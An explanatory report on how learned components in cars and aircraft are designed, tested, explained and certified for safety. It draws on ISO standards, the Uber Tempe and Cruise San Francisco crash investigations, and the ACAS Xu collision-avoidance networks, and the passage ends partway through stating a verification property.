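# Safety by Design for Autonomous Systems That Learn, and Whether Explainability Helps to Certify Them

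## What safety by design, certification and explanation mean for systems that learn

Safety by design means removing or reducing hazards through the requirements, architecture and operating limits that engineers set before and during development. Testing a finished product can reveal a hazard, but by then the choices that created it are expensive to undo. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing have worked this way for decades, with good results. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the 2022 fatality risk of commercial jet travel at 0.11 per million flights, or about one fatal accident in 25,000 years of daily flying.

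Those results came from systems whose behaviour people had written down. Cars, aircraft systems, industrial machines and medical devices now also contain learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps that use adjustable numbers, often millions of them. Training gradually changes these numbers until the outputs match a large set of examples. Developers collect pictures of pedestrians, for example, instead of writing a rule for what one looks like, and whatever rule the network learns is spread across its numbers.

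Whether a product may go on sale can depend on certification, a formal finding by an authority or an authorised independent body that the product meets set requirements. In Europe, certification of vehicles is called type approval. For many medical devices and some machines in the EU, a notified body makes the finding. This is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products before sale.

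Developers often support their application with a safety case, a structured and auditable argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo, the American robotaxi operator, uses one for its cars. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts as a claim ("the car avoids stopped vehicles"), evidence (test records, proofs, field data), and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Autonomy complicates all three arguments that *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes in a safety case: that the requirements are right, that the system is safe by design, and that it will stay safe in future operation.

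### Remove, guard, warn

Engineers rank safety measures in the order set out in ISO 12100, the international standard on the safe design of machines. The best measure removes the hazard, the next best guards people against it, and the last warns them about it. For example, a designer can remove the hazard by making a robot arm too weak to injure anyone. If the arm has to be strong, it needs a fence with a gate that cuts the power. A warning sign depends on people reading it every time, so it should cover only the risk that the other measures leave.

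BMW's Personal Pilot L3 is an example of the ranking applied to a system that learns. It drives the car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away, and it hands back control when it reaches its limits. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the system's development and regulatory approval, with simplified examples and illustrative numbers.

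The method starts from the operational design domain, the stated conditions (places, weather, speeds, traffic) for which the developers intend the system. In the sample product these are traffic jams on German motorways, by day or night and in tunnels, with doors closed and seat belts fastened. Rain, construction sites and motorway exits are excluded. Because the system won't start in rain, its sensors rarely have to work in rain. In another example, the team works out the acceptable failure rate for an automatic lane change, doubts that the planned sensors can achieve it, and drops the lane change from the product. Werling and colleagues say that changing the product in this way usually has the largest effect on risk. But a narrower domain can also make the safety target harder to meet, if the target is based on human drivers and they crash less in that domain.

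Guards come next, such as an emergency brake that overrides the part of the software responsible for a comfortable ride. The warning is the request for the driver to take over. The design does not rely on it much, because the car brings itself to a controlled stop in its lane if the driver fails to respond in time.

Some risk remains after all of this, which engineers call residual risk. Werling and colleagues consider a tree that falls into the gap between the car and the vehicle in front. They assume one fallen tree on the German motorway network every five years and no reaction from the car, and calculate six severe injuries per ten billion hours of driving. They accept this risk and set no requirement for fallen trees.

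George Pappas, a control engineer quoted in the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, says that safety engineers restrict a system's domain to reach a given level of safety, whereas machine-learning developers want a model that generalises across all environments.

### From a hazard to a line of code

Conventional standards require developers to trace each hazard through the design down to hardware and code. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics and software, works this way. Another example from Werling and colleagues shows the steps. The car ahead steers around a vehicle stopped half across the lane, and the automated car will crash if it stays in the middle of the lane. Suppose this situation arises once every 50 hours of driving and one in ten of the crashes is fatal. A car that never reacted would then cause a fatal crash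 every 500 hours. The team allows this scenario one fatal crash per billion hours, so the car may fail to react in at most one encounter in two million.

The team now writes a requirement (avoid a collision with a partially blocking vehicle) and assigns it an integrity level, from A to D, which determines how strict the development methods must be. The team then splits the requirement into smaller ones. A radar, a camera and a lidar (a laser scanner) must each look for the obstacle, and a small program called the voter must trigger the brakes when at least two of them report it. The standard requires automated analysis of the voter's code and tests that run every line and every branch. An auditor can trace any line of that code back through the requirements to the stopped vehicle.

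ISO 26262 deals with departures from the specification. If nobody specified that the car should slow down for potholes, hitting one at full speed does not count as a malfunction. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, for instance because a sensor or a learned component performs too poorly or a driver misuses the system in a foreseeable way. But *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) points out that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on how to set a numerical limit for the unknown hazards that may remain.

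### The 4+1 principles, and what learning does to them

Safety researchers at the University of York condensed what software safety standards have in common into the "4+1" principles, four on what developers must do and one on how sure they must be. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) uses these principles to find the gaps that arise when a system learns its behaviour from data.

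The first principle is that software safety requirements must address the software's contribution to hazards. One sentence is enough to do this for the voter, but a pedestrian detector would need a full description of a pedestrian in all postures, clothing and lighting. Developers turn to learning because nobody can write that description. Burton and McDermid use the term "semantic gap" for the resulting difference between what people intend and what they manage to specify. They attribute it to the complexity of the environment and of the system, and to the handover of decisions from a person who understands the context to a machine that does not.

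Next, engineers must preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them into smaller ones. "Do not hit pedestrians" can become "detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with a position error of at most one metre". They cannot go further and assign a share of that requirement to a given layer of the network. Instead, they have to express the intent through their choice of training images and a formula for scoring errors. If the formula scores all errors alike, a network can make up for missing a child by locating a few parked cars more accurately. The standards give little help with this. According to Werling and colleagues, ISO 21448 calls for a breakdown from vehicle-level risk to component performance but is vague about the method, and ISO/PAS 8800, the newer guidance on AI in road vehicles, treats the breakdown as already done.

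The third principle is that the software must satisfy its requirements. Testers can test the voter by running every line of its code, but the same test reveals almost nothing about a neural network, because its code repeats the same few multiplications and a single picture runs every line. Werling and colleagues state that no current perception system can meet the 50-metre requirement with certainty, and that intensive testing will always find violations. The requirement therefore becomes a rate. In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) weight every input that can occur in the operational design domain by how often it occurs, and require the share with a safe outcome to reach an acceptance threshold. Developers cannot measure that share directly, so they measure a stand-in, such as the fraction of correct detections in a finite test set, and hope that the two are close.

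Developers must then identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the software itself introduces. With the classical techniques, analysts take each component in turn and work out what would happen if it failed. A network that misses a pedestrian in an unusual coat has not failed in this sense, because it performed every multiplication correctly. Lee and colleagues add that developers of modern AI systems discover what a system can do after training it, so they also find some of its hazards late. One common response is a runtime monitor, a simpler and separately checked component that tracks the learned one in operation and takes over when a safety limit is near.

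The "+1" is the principle that confidence must match the risk, so software that could do more harm needs stronger evidence. Integrity levels achieve this for ordinary code by prescribing stricter methods at higher levels. Learned components have no such scale. Werling and colleagues note that the present version of the ISO guidance on AI recommends the same methods at every integrity level.

### Why testing afterwards cannot carry the load alone

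If the inside of a component resists analysis, the obvious alternative is to build the car, drive it a long way and count the crashes. The arithmetic is short. Assume that collisions happen independently and at a constant average rate, one per *m* kilometres. The probability of driving a distance *d* without any collision is then e^(−*d*/*m*). Suppose a fleet has driven *d* kilometres without a collision, and its developer wants to claim, with confidence *C*, that the true mean distance between collisions is at least *m*. A car exactly as bad as *m* must have had at most a 1 − *C* chance of getting through the test unscathed. Setting e^(−*d*/*m*) equal to 1 − *C* and solving gives the zero-failure rule:

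distance = −ln(1 − confidence) × target mean distance between failures

Burton and colleagues apply this calculation to a target of one collision per 3.85 million km. At 95% confidence the multiplier is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, so the fleet must drive roughly 11.5 million km without a collision (they give 11.6 million). At 99% confidence the distance rises to 17.7 million km. If one collision occurs, the fleet must drive about 18.3 million km in total, without a second collision, to support the 95% claim.

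A hundred cars averaging 50 km/h around the clock would cover 11.5 million km in a little over three months. But the count restarts with each software update, so a developer who retrains the network every few weeks would never finish. Harms rarer than collisions require much more testing. In Werling and colleagues' illustrative statistics, human drivers in traffic jams have ten fatal outcomes per billion hours. Showing with 95% confidence that an automated car is no worse would take about 300 million hours without a death, or 34,000 years of continuous driving for a single car. They use the term "approval trap" for the endless testing that results when developers build a system first and measure its safety afterwards.

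Developers can reduce how much testing they repeat when the software changes. The BMW team records the raw sensor data from its track experiments and runs each new software version on the recordings, so that drivers need not repeat the runs. This works for testing perception, because the recordings can show whether the new version correctly detects what was there. It works less well for driving decisions, because a car that braked earlier would have produced different sensor data.

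Two of the rule's assumptions are also questionable. The first is that the failure rate is constant. *CUBICS* (2026) argues that arguments from field data often assume a single global failure probability, although a learned component may do well in one situation and badly in another. Eleven million kilometres on dry motorways, for example, are weak evidence of how a vehicle will perform in snow at dusk. The second is the confidence level, which someone has to choose because, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes, ISO 21448 doesn't prescribe one. A developer could shorten the test by accepting less certainty, but the paper warns that a court might treat an unjustified reduction as negligence.

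### What redundancy buys

The textbook chapter *Safety*, from a Carnegie Mellon course on machine learning in production, recommends treating every learned model as an unreliable component and asking how to build a safe system around it. The classic way to do this is redundancy, and Werling and colleagues show how it also reduces the amount of testing needed.

They take the three sensors and the voter. Two sensors must miss the pedestrian before the car fails to brake. The team collects 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, in which the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. A sensor with no misses in 1,000 trials is not perfect, so the estimate adds one failure and two trials to each record, a standard correction that assumes every failure probability was equally likely at the start. That gives failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently,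 the chance that at least two fail together is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one in 90,000. To support the same number by testing the complete car as a sealed box, the team would need about 100,000 encounters without a single failure. Knowing the architecture has cut the data by a factor of 100.

The result is a worked example and depends heavily on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues themselves give a counterexample, which is that radar and lidar algorithms both struggle to tell a stationary object from its background and so tend to miss the same things. The assumption also saves the most data where the data cannot test it. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a circumstance that defeats two sensors at once, the true failure probability is about ten times the estimate, yet 1,000 test encounters would have about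 a 90% chance of including no such case.

The BMW team's remedies are different sensing principles, separate training data for each channel, and a statistical model that explicitly represents the shared causes. They concede that engineers can reduce common influences on performance but not eliminate them. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* is more skeptical of the whole approach, arguing that separate tests of each channel are hard to combine into one overall level of confidence. But treating the system as a sealed box does not solve the problem any better, and the architectural argument at least identifies the assumption that an assessor should challenge.

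Knowing the structure also lets a team fix the problems it finds. When Werling and colleagues simulate the half-blocked lane, the estimated risk of severe injury is about ten times the budget for the entire system, and the car's own speed appears to be the main cause. Lowering the top speed everywhere would make the product nearly useless, so they look at why vehicles stick out into the lane. They find congestion in the neighbouring lane and cap how much faster the car may go than the traffic there, a measure that no amount of test driving would have suggested.

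### What stands behind a recall of 99.5%

Component figures like those sensor failure rates come from test sets, which have faults of their own. The usual measure for a detector is recall, the share of real objects that it finds. Burton and colleagues lower a measured recall of 99.5% to 98.76% to account for wrong labels and for test data that may not represent the road. The method comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (2024), a workshop paper by Burton, Herd and Zacchi.

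Subjective logic is a calculus that splits each judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. Herd and Burton give formulas for calculating these values from test results. With *r* successes and *s* failures, belief is *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief is *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), and uncertainty is 2/(*r* + *s* + 2), which shrinks as the number of results grows. If the source of the evidence deserves only partial trust, the assessor multiplies belief and disbelief by the degree of trust and adds the amount removed to uncertainty. The final estimate is belief plus half the uncertainty.

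The following inputs reproduce the 98.76%. A detector finds 39,800 of 40,000 objects. A check of 1,000 labels finds three errors, which gives a trust of 997/1002 in the labelling. The assessors set their trust in the representativeness of the data at 0.99. Multiplying the detector's results by both trust values gives a belief of 98.0%, a disbelief of 0.5% and an uncertainty of 1.5%. Half of the uncertainty is then added to the belief.

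A drop of three quarters of a percentage point more than doubles the misses, from 5 in 1,000 objects to more than 12. An assessor who counts the whole uncertainty against the detector gets 20. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) is similarly conservative about labels alone, assuming that every wrong label hides a real safety failure that the test counted as a success.

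A larger test of the same kind would not help. With 40,000 objects, the uncertainty from sample size is already down to 0.005%, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from doubts about the data. Two thirds of it comes from the 0.99 for representativeness, which is an unmeasured judgement. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) shows the same problem with a traffic cone detector. Its 2,334 hits and 106 misses leave an uncertainty of only 0.0008, and the assessors then add more by hand because they do not know how good the dataset is. The size of the correction also varies. In an example from Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety*, a measured recall of 98% falls to a cautious 96%, and then to about 95% when the assessors account for how well the model's stated confidence matches its actual success rate.

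The adjusted figure is therefore less misleading than the raw one, but its second decimal place is not meaningful. The figure is useful for showing an assessor where the uncertainty is.

### Explaining a model and justifying an action

The reasoning so far about why a car is safe has not covered how its networks work internally. The voter argument, for example, includes nothing about which image features the camera network detects. It is a safety justification, an account of why an action or a system is safe, which may hold even if nobody knows how the model works internally. A model explanation, by contrast, is an account of why a model gave a particular output or of how it behaves in general.

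An explanation of a system's behaviour and a justification for considering it safe can each exist without the other. Suppose an analyst correctly shows that a network recognises pedestrians largely by the striped crossing under their feet. The component is dangerous, since people also cross elsewhere. The explanation would be very useful to an engineer, who could now collect pictures of people away from crossings, but it would not justify considering the component safe.

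A local explanation covers a single output of a model, for example a heat map over one camera image that marks the pixels which counted most towards "pedestrian". A global explanation covers the model's general behaviour and doesn't have to involve looking inside the model. Werling and colleagues, for example, describe varying an obstacle's position and angle, the car's speed and the rain, and then fitting a formula for how far away a sensor detects the obstacle. The design of such an experiment can determine which effects are found. On their simulated data, changing one factor at a time over 100 runs missed the effect of the obstacle's angle, while 96 runs that covered all combinations found it.

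Explanations also differ in how they are produced. Some models, such as short decision trees, have a built-in explanation because a person can read the steps the model takes. For a large neural network, developers usually apply a separate method after training to obtain a post hoc explanation. This explanation may lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation identifies what actually caused the output. A heat map that highlights the pedestrian can look right to everyone who sees it even though the network responded to the crossing. The basic check is to paint out the crossing, leave the pedestrian, and see whether the network still detects the pedestrian.

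Burton and colleagues claim that opacity weakens safe-by-design arguments and pushes developers towards statistical validation. Without a faithful explanation of why a component behaves well, an engineer cannot use the way it was built to argue that it is safe, and has to count how often it has behaved well instead. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) similarly lists the lack of explainability among the obstacles to justifying a learned component's decisions under safety constraints.

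The claim is persuasive for the component but less so for the whole system, because the design arguments based on the voter, the speed cap and the ban on driving in rain hold even if the network is completely opaque. Still, the less anyone understands the learned part, the more the surrounding design has to limit what that part can do, and the more the safety argument rests on statistics that soon reach their limits, as the zero-failure rule and the recall example show. Herd and Burton list explainability techniques alongside performance metrics and formal verification as possible evidence in a safety argument. On that view, explanations are one option among several, and their use has to be justified against the alternatives.

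Whether it does earn it in practice depends on who needs convincing. An engineer looking for a fault, an official deciding on an approval, a passenger and an ethics board want different things from an explanation, and some of them may want a safety justification instead. For any car, aircraft system, tractor or diagnostic device that acts on learned behaviour, there are four things to find out:

- What did the developers build in?
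- What did they test?
- What did they explain, and to whom?
- Did approval or trust depend on the explanation?

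## Two investigated crashes: Uber in Tempe, 2018, and Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Some of the fullest public answers to these four questions come from crash investigations, because investigators see records that companies usually keep private. Two American cases are especially well documented. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and a driverless Cruise taxi dragged an injured woman along a street in San Francisco.

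### Tempe, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted for automated driving struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The woman, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), died at the scene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

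The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software stored each object's label and predicted path, so the NTSB could list both for the seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane |
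| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The radar detected her about 350 feet (107 metres) away, which left plenty of room to stop, but the software predicted her path incorrectly. It predicted where an object would go from its past positions and the typical goal for its label. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated the object as new, usually predicting that it would stay where it was. If the label then held for a moment, the software began to use the goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to travel along that lane. The software therefore alternated between two wrong predictions,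 although her successive positions traced a line across the road.

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. That label would have helped, but only to a limited extent, because Uber's engineers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to pedestrians. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured movement if it kept tracking them as a pedestrian without interruption.

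### The second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, only hard braking was left. Uber had capped automated braking at 7 m/s², about 0.71 g, and the rate at which it could build up at 5 m/s³. When a situation required braking beyond these limits, the software held the brakes off for one second so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber called this "action suppression" and had introduced it because false alarms could make the car brake violently when there was no hazard. The software did not alert the operator when the one-second delay began.

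When it ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The design allowed maximum braking only if that could prevent the collision, not if it could only make the collision less severe. The car therefore sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gently. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and had looked up about a second before the impact. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

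Removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little. Braking that builds at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time left before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed to about 35 mph, or to about 23 mph with the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash.

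The Volvo also came from the factory with an emergency brake that could detect pedestrians. Uber and Volvo had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because Uber's radars and Volvo's used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's crossing with the brake on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, also staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a standard car of the same model. That car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply.

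The factory brake could have performed many of the functions of a runtime monitor, since it was a simpler system that someone else had already tested. Uber could have resolved the conflict between the factory brake and its own system before the crash. Afterwards, it moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system should have priority, and the two then ran together.

### Would more driving have exposed the problem?

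Uber limited the software to routes the company had mapped in advance and capped test speeds at 45 mph. For nearly everything else, the design relied on the operator, who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause of the crash and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators contributed to it. Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no safety manager whose sole job was to assess the risk of road testing. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. Uber had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely checked the video, which in this case showed the operator looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving.

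Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and none of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in its records involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. By the zero-failure rule, 50,000 trips without such a collision support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is at most one in about 17,000 trips. Even that claim is generous, because it assumes that the software stayed the same throughout.

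More trips would have improved this figure slowly, and they might have led to a near miss that somebody took seriously. But road testing had already revealed the hazard. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks (the NTSB's analysis says "occasionally"). Uber trained its operators for this on a closed course with motorised dummies, but did not require its software to expect jaywalkers. A reviewer could have found that gap without more road testing, by comparing the training manual with the software requirements. Extra driving may even have hidden the gap, because whenever an alert operator braked for a jaywalker, nobody learned what the software would have done.

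Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that the engineers fixed this fault, but much weaker evidence that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians safely.

Uber could start testing in Arizona without giving any authority a safety case or an explanation of its software, because the state required no application to test an automated car with a person inside. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require applications with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and that a group of experts review each application before the state grants a permit.

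### San Francisco: the wrong kind of collision

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, did need a permit, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had granted it one. After its crash, the company hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what it had told regulators. Cruise (2024) included both reports in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Neither firm was independent of Cruise in the way that the NTSB was independent of Uber, but both reports criticize the company harshly. Long passages of Exponent's report are blacked out.

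On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian stepped into a crosswalk against the signal and stopped in front of a human-driven Nissan, which hit her at about 22 mph. A driverless Cruise car was travelling in the next lane at 17.6 mph (28 km/h). Its software had tracked the woman and the Nissan correctly, and their predicted paths pointed to a possible collision. But the software planned only around objects that might enter the car's path, and did not account for one road user knocking another into that path.

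The Nissan carried the woman for 1.7 seconds and threw her in front of the Cruise car, where she landed 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only if it had started braking by the time she landed. The car began commanding braking and steering 0.25 seconds before contact, and it hit her at 18.6 mph. Cruise wrote in a blog post that the car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent concluded only that the collision "may not have been avoidable". It added that earlier braking might have made the impact less severe, but did not estimate by how much.

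The car's next action was certainly avoidable. Its collision detector used the latest tracking data to determine where the impact had occurred. Just before contact, the lidar sensors that supplied those data could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the neighbouring lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the car was designed to respond to a side impact by moving to the outermost lane and stopping there.

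The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off again. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but Cruise's map mislabelled the lane's edge. The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph. It stopped again because the rotation of one rear wheel no longer matched that of the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were in the side camera's view the whole time.

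Pulling over is meant as a safety measure, since a car that stops in live traffic can cause another crash. Here it did harm because the choice of manoeuvre depended on the same tracking that had just lost the pedestrian. Exponent also concludes that classifying her correctly would have made no difference to the dragging. The software had struggled to classify her as she fell, as Uber's had with Herzberg, but Cruise's collision response treated everything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a vulnerable road user.

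### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise learned of the dragging within hours. At 3:45 a.m. its director of systems integrity worked it out from data the car had sent to the remote assistance centre, and messaged colleagues. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees knew before the company briefed officials later that day. Notes from a preparatory meeting record the deputy general counsel's view that the car's second movement was the "biggest issue candidly".

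Nobody mentioned the dragging in the meetings on 3 October with the DMV or with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety. Cruise's staff intended to play a 45-second video that showed everything and then answer questions, but a poor internet connection disrupted it. NHTSA received the full video that afternoon. The DMV maintains that the version it saw ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel thinks that Cruise probably played, or tried to play, the whole video, and it found no proof that anyone set out to deceive. It interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. In its view, the argument over the video does not matter, because Cruise should have told the officials in words.

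The written record is less open to dispute. A standing order required companies to send NHTSA a description of events before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports of 3 and 10 October and first included it in its report of 3 November, after pressure from General Motors. Hours after senior members of Cruise's press team had learned that the car did not stop immediately, the team was still telling reporters that it had.

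NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because the car's behaviour suggested that Cruise's vehicles could not respond safely in incidents involving pedestrians, and because the omission had hindered the department in judging whether the cars were safe. On 1 December the Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to show why it should not face sanctions for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Fortune (2024) reported in January that the alleged cover-up could bring a fine of $1.5 million, that Cruise had offered to pay $75,000, and that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. Cruise later accepted penalties from state and federal authorities.

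The second ground for suspension concerns disclosure and has little to do with explaining a model. The missing fact was that the car had driven on with a person underneath it, which anyone who had watched the whole video could have reported. Explanation became important afterwards. Cruise had been able to put cars on the road without explaining a crash like this one, but before the DMV would consider restoring the permit, it asked for a root cause analysis, evidence that Cruise had tested its changes, and the reason Cruise had not shared complete data at the start.

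### What the logs could explain

Both sets of investigators could assign causes because the engineers had divided the software into stages and stored what passed between them. Perception labelled and located objects, prediction estimated where they would go, and planning chose a manoeuvre. The NTSB could see that the software had changed an object's label, discarded its track history and predicted the wrong path. Exponent could see that the software had located an object incorrectly, which led it to classify the collision as a side impact and then choose the wrong manoeuvre.

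These explanations describe the system as a whole and leave its learned parts largely unexplained. The NTSB did not explain why the classifier kept switching between "vehicle" and "other", and did not need to, because it could trace the harm to rules that people had written and could rewrite, such as discarding the history after each new label. The explanations also avoid much of the doubt about whether a heat map is faithful to the system, because a stored label is the value that the next stage used.

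Most of the gaps in the Cruise record concern people. Fortune (2024) reported in May that the inquiry had reconstructed nearly every detail of the accident but could not establish what the remote assistance team saw. In notes from an earlier internal review, one remote operator described audible bumps and another described the car as already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either operator.

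If a single end-to-end network, which turns sensor data directly into steering and braking, had been driving in Tempe, investigators would have had less evidence. They would still have had the sensor recordings, the commands and the car's speed. They would also still have discovered the distracted operator, the disabled factory brake, the missing safety plan and any braking limits that engineers had added outside the network, which together cover a large share of what the NTSB criticised. But without the list of labels and paths, they could not have found that the software repeatedly discarded its record of where Herzberg had been.

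If they kept the exact version of the network, they could try to recover some of this by replaying the recording with the bicycle removed, or with a crosswalk added, to see whether the car braked. Such tests can show which circumstances made the network fail. But the altered scenes are artificial, and, as with BMW's track recordings, a replay is less reliable for driving decisions than for perception. The tests would also give engineers a pattern of failures to train against, whereas Uber's engineers had a specific rule to change.

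The important boundary is between stages, and a stage can itself be a neural network. Cruise's prediction stage was an end-to-end learned model, yet Exponent could still examine the paths it produced. Developers who want a larger network could keep some of this benefit by making it output objects and predicted paths as well as commands, but investigators would then have to check that the commands depended on those objects and paths.

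### What the rules require cars to record

Volvo's standard recorders in the Tempe car stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact, mainly on the car's motion and restraints. Investigators could have established only the car's speed and that nobody braked in time from this data alone. All the information on how the driving software labelled objects and predicted their paths came from Uber's own logs, which the company handed over.

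General recording rules cover data closer to what the Volvo modules recorded. The US regulation on event data recorders covers quantities such as speed, braking and airbag deployment. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, adds a log of events such as the system switching on or off, requests for the driver to take over, and emergency manoeuvres. That log can show whether the person or the software was driving, but not why the software failed to brake for someone it had detected. US federal guidance from 2017 listed data recording among twelve safety topics for automated cars, but companies were free to ignore it.

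NHTSA's 2021 standing order required companies to report crashes, which is different from requiring them to record data. The company writes the description, and at Cruise a paralegal who did not know that the car had dragged the pedestrian drafted the first one. The DMV came closer to what an investigator needs when it asked Cruise for all nine camera views, from 60 seconds before contact until the police had the car disabled. But it asked only for video, which shows the car pulling away but not the side-impact finding or the faulty map that made it do so. To capture those, a rule would have to require the outputs of each stage, the software and map versions, and a recording that continues after the first impact. In San Francisco, the software began to lose track of the pedestrian before the car hit her, but the false side-impact finding and the decision to pull over came afterwards, in the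 8.8 seconds the car took to come to rest.

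## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks: safety by proof and by runtime monitor

Before a learned component goes into service, engineers can check how it will behave over a whole range of inputs, if the component is small enough. Much of the research on such checks uses the neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft.

ACAS Xu updates its advice once a second. Its seven inputs describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The output is either "clear of conflict" (carry on) or a turn to the left or right, which can be weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). ACAS Xu can also advise an aircraft to climb or descend, but the best-known networks cover only the turns.

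Engineers calculated the advice in advance with dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible outcomes to find the best action in each situation. This produced a table with a score for every piece of advice in 120 million situations. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018), the table took up more than 2 GB even after engineers had thinned it out by a factor of 180. It had to be below about 120 MB to fit on existing aircraft computers, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the table.

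This makes ACAS Xu an unusually convenient learned component, because the table holds an official answer for every situation on its grid.

A single network with about 600,000 adjustable numbers needed only 2.4 MB and gave the table's advice in 98% of situations, but running it took 50 times as long as looking up the advice in the table. Julian and colleagues therefore split the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of the nine values of the time input and the five kinds of previous advice, and trained a small network on each part. Only one network has to run at a time, which removed the delay.

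In ten million simulated encounters, the first set of 45 networks led to near mid-air collisions about 25% more often than the table did. After changes to the training, the rate fell to 1.45 per 10,000 encounters, about the same as the table's 1.47, though the networks reversed turns somewhat more often.

### A property written as inequalities

Even ten million simulations leave gaps between the situations they cover. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove statements about every input in a given range. This is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a written requirement.

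Each of the networks they examined has five inputs, because the time and the previous advice determine which network is used. It has five outputs, one score for each piece of advice, and the advice with the lowest score is chosen. Between the inputs and outputs are six layers of 50 units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds them up and applies a function called a ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). Each network therefore contains 300 ReLUs.

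One of the properties, φ₃, is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. As inequalities, the situation is:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- direction to the intruder within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
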